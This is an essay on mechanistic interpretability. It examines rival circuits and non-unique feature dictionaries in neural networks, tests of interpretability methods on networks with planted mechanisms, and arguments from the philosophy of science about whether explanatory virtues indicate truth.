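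Locating the algorithm is a more serious problem. Two first-layer neurons each carry $x_1 \vee x_2$, and the shortest algorithm passes whichever neuron is taken to represent this value.

### Evidence from larger models

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. This is weak evidence that the problem persists in larger networks, because those layers are as small as the toy networks and the earlier layers were too large to search. They grant that the problem may not carry over to language models, but say that anyone who thinks it doesn't should explain why.

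Rival mechanisms also seem to exist in GPT-2. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched for a circuit for the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero, yet the two had only 96 connections in common. Twenty circuits found this way shared only 11.

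Part of the reason is that the test is lenient, since it checks only whether the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this kind of objective with one that required circuits to match the model's predictions across the whole vocabulary. The lowest overlap between any two circuits, as a share of all the connections in either, rose from 6% to 34% under the stricter objective. A stricter test therefore makes the circuits considerably more alike, though they can still be very different.

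A circuit can also pass without showing how the model normally does the task. One of Chen and colleagues' circuits has three connections and is right 86.7% of the time. It runs through head 10.7, one of Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Movers. The circuit gets the right answer in isolation through a head that seems to work against that answer in the intact model. Chen and colleagues maintain that their circuits are causally relevant, but say researchers should stop treating any one of them as *the* mechanism.

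Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar redundancy among individual neurons. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question about the main character. This usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

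This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where it preferred it more strongly. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. It is plausible, though, because many different small changes can tip a close decision. If it holds, researchers should expect fewer rival circuits for behaviours that a model performs confidently.

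### No single dictionary of features

Features raise the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature is made up of smaller ones). They compared sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items.

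Adding items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such items tended to improve the reconstruction. Still larger dictionaries also contained new items of this kind.

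Leask and colleagues tested whether items are atomic by training a second autoencoder to rewrite the directions in a large dictionary as sums of more basic ones. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an item's parts, a language model picked the right item out of five 73% of the time.

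The evidence against completeness is good, at least for dictionaries of these sizes, but the evidence against atomicity is weaker. The parts account for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes one item from another. Later layers might also use an item as a single unit. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

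Different virtues favour different dictionaries, so they don't settle which one to use. The largest dictionary has less than half the reconstruction error of the smallest, but the smallest is simpler and its items tend to be more general. We can use description length to trade these off, but the result depends on the code we choose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

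### Explanations as answers to questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a framework for telling when rival explanations are equally good. The title refers to neuroscientists who scanned a dead salmon's brain and used a standard analysis to find regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper recommends checking interpretability results against randomised networks to catch similar mistakes, but several incompatible explanations could pass that check.

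In this framework, researchers have to specify three things: the questions they want an explanation to answer, with a weight $\mu$ for each; the set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations; and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The questions can be about interventions, such as what the network would output if a certain neuron were off. An explanation $e$ is then judged by its average error,

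$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network and $S_e(q)$ is the answer according to the explanation. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. They could agree to ignore which activation level counts as 1, for example, which would merge many of the XOR explanations.

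The paper illustrates this with a network that has two pathways. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability $p$. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input. The output is 1 if either of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \vee B.$$

The admissible explanations are the four possible circuits: the empty circuit, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$. Any component outside the circuit stays at 0, even when the question is about an intervention on it.

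Suppose first that only the network's output for each input matters. The network outputs $X$. In the circuit $\{A\}$, $B$ is 0, so the output is $A$, which equals $X$. The circuit $\{B\}$ gives the same result by symmetry, and $\{A, B\}$ is the whole network, so none of these three circuits has any error. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever the input is 1, and its error is $p$.

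Minimality rules out $\{A, B\}$, since one component is enough to reproduce the behaviour, which leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. Swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that doesn't depend on the components' names, including one based on simplicity or generality, must rank the two circuits equally. A researcher could break the tie only with an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order.

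Now add questions about what happens when a researcher sets one component to a fixed value:

| Intervention | Network | $\{A\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | **$X$** | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | **0** | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | **$X$** | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | **0** | $X$ |

The entries in bold are wrong for one of the two inputs. Setting $B$ to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever the input, but according to $\{A\}$ the output is still $X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. If $A$ is set to 0, the network still outputs $X$ through $B$, but according to $\{A\}$ the output is 0, which is wrong when $X$ is 1. The circuit $\{B\}$ is wrong in the corresponding cases. If the five questions have equal weight and both inputs are equally likely, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ each have an error of 0.2, the empty circuit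 has an error of 0.7, and $\{A, B\}$ has no error.

So minimality had excluded the right answer. The simpler circuits fitted the original evidence perfectly, but anyone who believed one of them for its simplicity would have been wrong. $A$ and $B$ are each sufficient for the behaviour, but that doesn't show that the other component plays no part. Many of the rival circuits in GPT-2 may be compatible in the same way, as long as nobody claims that one of them is the whole mechanism.

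Wang and colleagues' completeness test would have caught this mistake, because the circuit $\{A\}$ stops working when $A$ is removed, while the full model still works. Their version of minimality would also have kept both components, since removing $B$ affects performance once $A$ has been removed.

### Ways to deal with the rivals

Supporters of the virtues can reply that the virtues still reduce the number of candidate explanations. In the second XOR network, a preference for short algorithms leaves only one, apart from the choice of labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity as a way to restrict the admissible explanations or to give some a higher prior probability. But this reply concedes that the virtues may leave several explanations, and they may also rule out the true one. The short XOR algorithm uses only one of the two neurons that carry $x_1 \vee x_2$,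 while the longer versions use both. This may be another case of simplicity favoring $\{A\}$ over $\{A, B\}$. Networks often contain redundant parts, which is a reason to be suspicious of the smallest circuit that works.

It can also be unclear which circuit is minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a three-part circuit that fails if any one part is removed but works if a particular two are removed together. A search that removes one part at a time would stop at all three parts and miss the one-part circuit.

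A different reply is that rival explanations may match at a higher level of abstraction. Two circuits could use different heads to carry out the same algorithm, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, report evidence of this for a copying task. Anyone who takes this view no longer claims to know which components carry out the algorithm, but still claims to know what the algorithm is. The reply doesn't always work, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports rival circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. The match can also be trivial, because interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. All 45,543 explanations of the XOR network match in that they describe it as computing XOR, but that is only the behaviour they were supposed to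 explain. The reply is informative only if researchers choose a level that still describes the intermediate steps.

The two-pathway example suggests a better approach: looking for interventions on which the rival explanations make different predictions. If at least one explanation passes every test, adding tests can only narrow the set that do. Researchers who take this approach concede that the usual tests are too weak, and they justify their choice by new evidence rather than by the explanatory virtues. In practice, it is hard to know where to intervene. We knew where the two pathways were in the example, but redundant pathways in a large model may be active only on some inputs. A circuit of 26 heads also has about 67 million subsets to test. More sophisticated interventions don't guarantee a unique answer either. All 159 placements in the XOR network passed the patching test perfectly,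 and almost any algorithm can pass if researchers allow a flexible enough map between activations and the algorithm's variables.

Finally, perhaps nobody needs a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that lets them do so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that the right questions depend on the researcher's purpose, but that once the questions are fixed, which explanations answer them best is objective. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

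This is sensible, but it gives up the inference from an explanation's virtues to the mechanism. The choice between rivals also still matters in practice. Someone who only wants to predict the two-pathway network's ordinary output can use $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ or $\{A, B\}$, but someone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs $\{A, B\}$, because if they remove only $A$, the network will still produce the same outputs through $B$.

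## Testing the virtues on networks whose mechanism is known

$\{A\}$ is clearly not the whole mechanism of the two-pathway network, because the full mechanism is given at the start of the example. Researchers can create the same situation with transformers by building a network around a mechanism they choose, applying an interpretability method to it, and comparing the resulting explanation with that mechanism.

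Interpretability researchers could measure whether explanatory virtues are truth-conducive by taking many networks with known mechanisms, picking the most virtuous explanation of each, and counting how often it is right. Few sciences can run such a test. Philosophers have had to argue from general principles and the history of science, because nobody has a collection of universes with known laws in which to count how often the simpler theory is true.

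### Planting a mechanism

The most direct way to get a network whose mechanism is known is to write its weights instead of training them. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into a working transformer. The paper compares interpretability research without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without looking at a familiar shape.

The mechanism of a compiled network is known for certain, but the network is very different from a trained one. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. The network also lacks superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with overlapping directions.

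Even in these simple networks, an explanation can fit the behaviour without matching the program compiled into the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the program from the compiled weights. The model reproduced the original exactly in more than 30% of cases, while more than 70% of its programs computed the right function. Roughly 40% of its programs therefore computed the right function but differed from the original, though some of the differences may be trivial.

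Gupta and colleagues wanted networks that were more realistic but still had known circuits. They assigned each part of an intended circuit to a component of a new network. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its activation from another input, and rewarded the network for changing its output exactly as the circuit would. Components outside the circuit could still contribute, so they swapped those activations too and penalised any change in the output.

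The result was 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified indirect object circuit. On validation examples, the main networks responded to both kinds of swap exactly as intended. But when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead, some components outside the circuit also affected the output. This may only confirm that zeroing activations is an unreliable test, or it may mean that the planted circuits do not quite capture the networks' whole mechanism.

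Researchers can test feature-finding methods without a network. They generate random directions, add a few together to make each artificial activation, and check whether a sparse autoencoder finds the original directions.

### Recovering planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-search methods on 16 of their networks. One method, ACDC, patches connections one at a time and discards those that barely affect the output, so it selects for faithfulness. Another, subnetwork probing, learns which components to keep, with a penalty for each one kept, so it trades faithfulness against sparsity. ACDC was clearly better at finding the planted connections. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. In earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, the two methods performed about equally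 well.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested more methods on both planted and ordinary networks. In ordinary networks nobody knows the true circuit, so they scored faithfulness. For a circuit $C_k$ containing a fraction $k$ of the network's connections, let $f(C_k)$ be 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit and 1 if it matches the full model. The score is

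$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

and lower is better. It combines faithfulness with minimality, but minimality counts for little. A method whose circuits fail completely until they have 2% of the connections, and match the model perfectly from then on, scores 0.02. One that needs only 0.5% scores 0.005.

Recovery could be measured directly for the planted network, a simplified indirect object circuit in a six-layer transformer. The figure in the table is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing should give 0.5.

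| Method | What it selects for | Recovery, planted network | Faithfulness gap, GPT-2 small | Faithfulness gap, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimated effect of each connection, averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with mean ablation | Estimated effect of each connection, in one step | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
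| Uniform gradient sampling | Faithfulness, with a price per connection | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | Similarity between one component's output and the next one's input | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching | Measured effect of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | Nothing | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but had the worst recovery in the planted network. Across the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between recovery in the planted network and faithfulness in GPT-2 small is about zero. For faithfulness in Qwen-2.5, it is about 0.65. These are different networks, so a method could suit one better than another. Mueller and colleagues also had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. There was only one planted network, and even the random ranking's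 score there differed from its expected value by 0.06, so small differences in recovery mean little.

Since then, methods have improved mostly in faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, in which entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. But the competition scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve, so its results are not evidence that the new methods recover more of the true connections.

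Comparing circuits with ones that people found by hand is no substitute for testing on networks whose mechanism is known. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, ran six algorithms on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. One produced a circuit with a perfect faithfulness score, but its top heads included none of those that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Another recovered two thirds of those heads but had a faithfulness score of only 0.217. Since GPT-2 seems to contain several circuits that can do this task, a circuit without Wang and colleagues' heads could still describe something real.

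In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness on ten of Gupta and colleagues' networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models. They compared pairs of same-sized circuits to see whether the more faithful one also matched the network's answers more often on new inputs. Among circuits from four search methods, the more faithful one matched less often in 8.7% of pairs from Gupta and colleagues' networks and 18.0% of pairs from the pretrained models. Ablation seems to be part of the cause, because it changes the inputs that the circuit receives. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

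In nine of Geng and colleagues' ten planted networks, circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients agreed with the network more often, on average, than the planted circuit did. In one, they agreed on every test example, compared with 97.8% for the planted circuit. A researcher who chose by fit would have rejected the true circuit. But the rivals may not have been very wrong. Geng and colleagues counted every outgoing connection of a planted component as part of the circuit, including any that do nothing, so a rival of the same size could keep the whole mechanism and replace idle connections with useful ones.

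### Recovering planted features

Sparse autoencoders can fit activations well, with the right sparsity, and still miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK autoencoders recovered 43% of the true features. The other three kinds recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

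A researcher could not have picked out the TopK dictionary by its explanatory virtues. All four dictionaries fitted the data about equally well, were equally sparse, and had the same description length by the formula discussed earlier, at most $20 \times (7 + \log_2 3{,}200)$, or about 373 bits per activation. A code with shorter labels for common items might have separated them. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, the difference in recovery was even larger. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while a closely related dictionary recovered three out of 3,200. They suggest that TopK succeeded because it strictly fixes the number of active items for every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

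Another kind, the Matryoshka autoencoder, is trained for generality as well as sparsity. The first part of its dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so common, general features tend to come first. The Matryoshka autoencoder was one of the three that did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' test, but it performed best in a larger one.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many formed hierarchies, so that a feature like "dog" could be active only when "animal" was. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the planted features most closely, despite poor reconstruction. Their best score for detecting when a feature was active was about 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the correct labels. An autoencoder that selects its latents one at a time had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. With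 the features placed in fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse, because it used accidental overlaps between directions.

An obvious explanation for the Matryoshka results is that Korznikov and colleagues' features were independent, so the autoencoder had no general categories to find. That would fit Sober's view that a virtue is evidence only when facts about the subject make it so. But the studies also differ in other ways, such as the size of the dictionary relative to the number of features, and Matryoshka autoencoders still did better when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns against treating percentages from different synthetic datasets as a common recovery rate. It also cites a comparison in which the sparsity that gave the most accurate directions differed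 from the one that best predicted when features were active.

The case for sparsity depends on how sparse the true features are. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that autoencoders generally cannot recover all the features unless these are extremely sparse, and supports this with synthetic data. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a different training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 features, but each activation combined only three of them. Nobody knows how sparse a language model's features are, so it is unclear which result applies better to language models.

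On real activations, largely random autoencoders score about as well on the usual tests as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating variables such as a city's country. But the researchers proposed those variables, and a model may not use all of them. No method did well at locating a "carry the one" variable in addition problems, perhaps because the models don't have one.

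### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

These studies mostly test whether a method finds what researchers planted. A method could fail because it searches badly, even if simpler explanations are more likely to be true, or succeed because the interventions had already ruled out every rival explanation. To test simplicity or generality as a virtue, researchers would need to take explanations that fit the evidence equally well and count how often the simpler or more general one is correct.

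None of the benchmarks above makes this comparison. Mueller and colleagues combine size and faithfulness in one score, while Geng and colleagues compare only circuits of equal size. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to find circuits, compares circuits with equal faithfulness but treats the smaller one as better from the start. Korznikov and colleagues come closest, because their four dictionaries fitted about equally well and one was much nearer the truth. But the dictionaries were also equally sparse, so the result shows that other things matter but doesn't show whether sparsity helps.

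*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has a design that researchers could adapt. It trains autoencoders on synthetic activations with known features and checks whether the scores people normally use to judge autoencoders correlate with recovery of those features. A similar experiment on simplicity would have these steps:

1. Plant a mechanism in each of a large number of networks.
2. For each network, find two explanations that match it equally well on the same inputs and interventions, where one is simpler by a measure chosen in advance.
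3. Check which of the two describes the planted mechanism, and leave out pairs where neither does.
4. Count how often the simpler one is right. If it is right about half the time, simplicity is not evidence of truth in these networks.

This test would need more networks than Gupta and colleagues built. If the simpler explanation were right in 60% of their 86 networks, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the result could be chance. Around 200 networks would usually be enough to detect such an effect. Testing several pairs of explanations on the same network would help less, because the results would all depend on one mechanism.

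A harder problem is choosing which mechanisms to plant. Suppose some networks have only pathway $A$, plus a component $B$ that does nothing, while others are redundant, with both pathways from the earlier example. The circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ both reproduce the ordinary behaviour of every network, but the smaller circuit is right only for the single-pathway networks. If researchers make 10% of the networks redundant, choosing the simpler circuit will be right 90% of the time. If they make 60% redundant, it will be right 40% of the time. The success rate therefore reflects only the mix of networks the researchers chose.

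Tests on Gupta and colleagues' networks would probably favour simplicity for this reason. Their circuits come from simple programs, and the training discourages backup components, since a component that compensated for a swap would stop the output from changing as it should. Each network also performs only one task, so none can be used to test whether one circuit that covers two tasks is more likely to be correct than two separate ones. Testing this would require networks that perform several tasks, some with shared circuits and some without.

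### Are planted mechanisms too clean?

Results from planted mechanisms may not carry over to learned ones, which are probably messier. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and do very little. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single direction, and accept that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. Geng and colleagues found that choosing between circuits by faithfulness gave the worse one about twice as often in pretrained models as in planted networks, which is also some reason for concern.

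Both benchmarks' creators reply that a method which fails on an easy case is unlikely to work on a hard one. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but not to trust a method that succeeds. Planted networks are also not always easier. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in theirs were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. That could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, although the version with integrated gradients did well.

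They also reply that their networks resemble ordinary ones. The weights they examined have a similar distribution, and their networks are closer than compiled ones to ordinary networks in how accuracy changes when the components that ACDC rejects are removed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their synthetic data reproduce several known patterns from language models, such as Matryoshka autoencoders finding better features despite poor reconstruction. Chanin and other researchers had reported these patterns before the benchmark existed, so this is weaker evidence than a new prediction would be. It still has some value, because the main ranking stayed the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed many of the settings. But a mechanism can differ greatly from a learned one even if the weights look similar, and the amount of redundancy matters more for simplicity than the distribution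 of weights does.

Researchers could avoid this objection by using ordinary trained networks small enough that they can check the mechanisms thoroughly, since training would then determine how often the simpler mechanism occurs. Wu and colleagues' permutation networks come close to this, because the proofs helped to show which networks followed their account. To test simplicity, researchers would need similar results for a few hundred networks on a range of tasks, along with rival explanations that fit each network equally well. They could then measure how often the simpler explanation is true, though only for networks far smaller than the ones people most want to understand.

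## The pessimistic meta-induction and the argument it answers

Until someone runs such a test, researchers can defend an explanation by citing how well it has worked. Wang and colleagues, for instance, correctly predicted which sentences would cause GPT-2 to make mistakes. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such success is a reason to think a theory is true, mostly drawing their examples from physics and chemistry.

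### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realism is the view that our best-confirmed theories are approximately true, and that the unobservable things they describe, such as electrons, exist. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". An example from Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, is quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the electron's magnetic moment to better than one part in a billion. If there were nothing like an electron, this would be extraordinary luck. The argument has three premises:

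1. Some theories predict very accurately, including things that nobody had observed when the theory was proposed.
2. This success would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true.
3. We should prefer an explanation of the success that does not require a miracle.
4. So these theories are probably at least roughly true.

Richard Boyd added that scientists rely on their theories of unobservable things when they design instruments and decide which new hypotheses to take seriously. These methods work well, which he argued would be surprising if the theories behind them were badly wrong. In *Scientific Realism* (1999), Stathis Psillos used this point to defend inference to the best explanation. Scientists choose theories by this kind of inference, and those theories keep succeeding. Psillos argued that the best explanation is that the inference tends to lead to the truth.

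This defence uses inference to the best explanation to show that inference to the best explanation is reliable. Psillos replied that he doesn't assume his conclusion as a premise but only follows the rule he is defending, as people do when they defend deductive logic with deductive arguments. That may reassure someone who already trusts the rule, but it doesn't help anyone deciding whether to trust it, which is our question about the explanatory virtues.

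In 1980, van Fraassen offered a different explanation of scientific success. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the theories they still hold are successful ones, whether or not they are true. Realists answer that this explains why accepted theories fit the results scientists used to select them, but not why those theories also predict new results. This is a good answer, but it means only success on new data can support the no-miracles argument.

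### From theories to explanations of networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) extend the argument to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue in three stages that the features in a good explanation are real parts of the network's computation, even though nobody has a direct test for this.

The first argument is about science. In the second, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a trained network as if it were a theory, since it condenses a large amount of data and predicts new cases. They argue that networks predict so well that it would be miraculous if their internal representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. They conclude that a successful network contains what they call an ur-explanation, an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of its own learned structures.

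The third stage concerns the explanations that researchers propose:

1. An explanation $E$ predicts the network's activations very accurately at each layer.
2. Interventions show that those activations represent something and that the network uses them.
3. If $E$ did not roughly match the network's ur-explanation, this success would be a remarkable coincidence.
4. So $E$ probably does roughly match it.

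The second stage is questionable because a network can predict well by memorising answers or combining many crude rules, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. But the third stage hardly depends on the second. A network trained on an arbitrary rule that corresponds to nothing in the world still computes its answers somehow, and an explanation can be right or wrong about how. The argument doesn't support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique, because a network with two redundant procedures would be just as successful as a network with one.

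The third premise is the weakest. In physics, it is at least plausible that very few false theories could be accurate to one part in a billion. In interpretability, wrong explanations pass tests too often for their success to count as a miracle. Wu and colleagues ran the coset interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and still got the expected results. Van Fraassen's explanation also fits circuit searches well. A method that keeps whichever connections best preserve the output will return a faithful circuit, so faithfulness on the inputs used in the search needs no further explanation.

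Ayonrinde and Jaburi do ask for more than this. On their definition, an explanation has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its output. They mention only one example that might qualify, an account of modular addition in a small network. Some other explanations, they say, match less well from layer to layer and change the network's performance when researchers patch them in. For circuits, they recommend formal hypothesis tests, but they admit in a footnote that the tests people run in practice may provide "much too weak evidence". The whole third stage depends on the premise that this admission concerns. The argument could work for an explanation that had passed tests that almost any false one would fail, but researchers would first have to show that the tests are that strict.

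### Laudan's two arguments

Laudan (1981) argued in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* that the history of science refutes the link between success and truth. He listed twelve once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing.

One example is the theory of the optical ether, a medium that physicists thought filled all of space and carried light as waves. In the nineteenth century, they used it to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's version also implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but experimenters found the spot. Laudan recalls that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists now believe that no such medium exists.

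Another is the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. The theory explained how heat is conducted and what heat does in chemical reactions, and scientists including Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace used it. Physicists now think that heat is a transfer of energy and that there is no such fluid.

Philosophers have read Laudan's argument in two ways. On the first reading, it is an induction:

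1. Most of the successful theories of the past were false.
2. Present successful theories are like past ones in the relevant respects.
3. So most present successful theories are probably false.

Laudan supported the pessimistic meta-induction with a guess that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to something real, one could find six successful past theories whose terms do not. He did not count them, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out that scholars would first have to agree on what counts as one theory and what counts as success. It also objects that the induction ignores the specific evidence for each present theory, which would make collecting more evidence seem pointless.

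On the second reading, the cases are counterexamples to the second premise of the no-miracles argument. The ether theory was successful but not even roughly true, because a theory cannot be roughly true if the main thing it describes does not exist. So a theory can succeed without being roughly true, and its success must then have some other explanation. This version is stronger because it doesn't need the list to be a fair sample and makes no prediction about present theories.

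How much Laudan's list proves depends on what realists claim. If they claim that every successful theory is roughly true, one counterexample is enough to refute them. But most claim only that successful theories are usually roughly true. To refute that, Laudan would have to show that cases like the ether are common, which raises the problem of counting again.

Another of Laudan's examples is closer to mechanism claims about networks. Between about 1920 and 1960, geology was a successful science even though most geologists believed that the continents do not move sideways. The continents were real, but geologists were wrong about the mechanisms that shaped them. An account of a circuit can fail in the same way, since attention heads exist but researchers may be wrong about what they do. Features are more like the ether, because researchers posit them to explain the activations.

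### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford gave a different historical argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). It concerns the scientists who choose theories and how well they can think of the alternatives:

1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of.
2. In many past cases, there were serious rivals that nobody had thought of. They fitted the evidence of the time about as well, and scientists later accepted them.
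3. Present scientists are not much better at thinking of all the serious rivals.
4. So there are probably serious rivals to many present theories that nobody has thought of.

One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. In 1868, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, a child resembles its parents because their bodies produced the particles that formed it. Stanford argues that Darwin did not consider that parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material. Darwin's evidence did not rule this out, and later biologists accepted a theory of this kind.

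Van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection to inference to the best explanation was that the true explanation might not be among those considered. Stanford adds historical evidence that it often was not, even when very good scientists had carefully examined the known rivals. Appealing to explanatory virtues does not solve this problem, because researchers cannot compare the virtues of an explanation they have not thought of.

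Stanford's argument also avoids a common reply to Laudan, that present theories are far more successful than past ones. Better evidence can strengthen the case for a theory over its known rivals without making scientists better at imagining new ones. The third premise is the disputable one, because there are many more scientists now, with better instruments and mathematics, and they may search the possibilities more thoroughly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument also needs support from the pessimistic induction. If new theories usually keep most of what the old ones described, the alternatives nobody has thought of may not be radically different from the theories we have.

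The premise is true of some neural networks and false of others. Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit in their XOR network by computer, so they could not have missed an alternative within that class. For a large language model, nobody can list the possible mechanisms, and researchers have had only a few years to think about them. An explanation can also be hard to think of because it is unlike anything a person would design. People know how to add numbers by carrying or with a clock face, but they have no ready description of 3,200 neurons that each make the answer slightly more likely.

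### Is the list of failures a fair sample?

Laudan's list includes the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy and the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. Putnam and others limited their claims to mature sciences, which would exclude both. Laudan replied that philosophers tend to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes it true by definition that mature theories survive. He also pointed out that the ether belongs to nineteenth-century mathematical physics, which is mature by any reasonable standard. Limiting the claim to mature sciences therefore removes several of his weaker cases but leaves some of the best.

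Realists who exclude immature sciences from the list of failures must also exclude them from the argument for realism. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the no-miracles argument in interpretability. The field's main methods are a few years old and its members disagree about what a feature is, so it would be hard to describe as mature.

Other realists set a stricter test, that a theory must predict new phenomena. Many theories on Laudan's list would fail it, but the ether theory passes because it predicted the bright spot. Critics of realism have since looked for more cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a list of 13 from Timothy Lyons and a partly overlapping list of 20 from Peter Vickers. Both include Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, which correctly predicted spectral lines of ionised helium although electrons do not move in the orbits he described.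 Realists now mostly reply that the false parts of such theories did not produce the predictions, so they must say which parts did.

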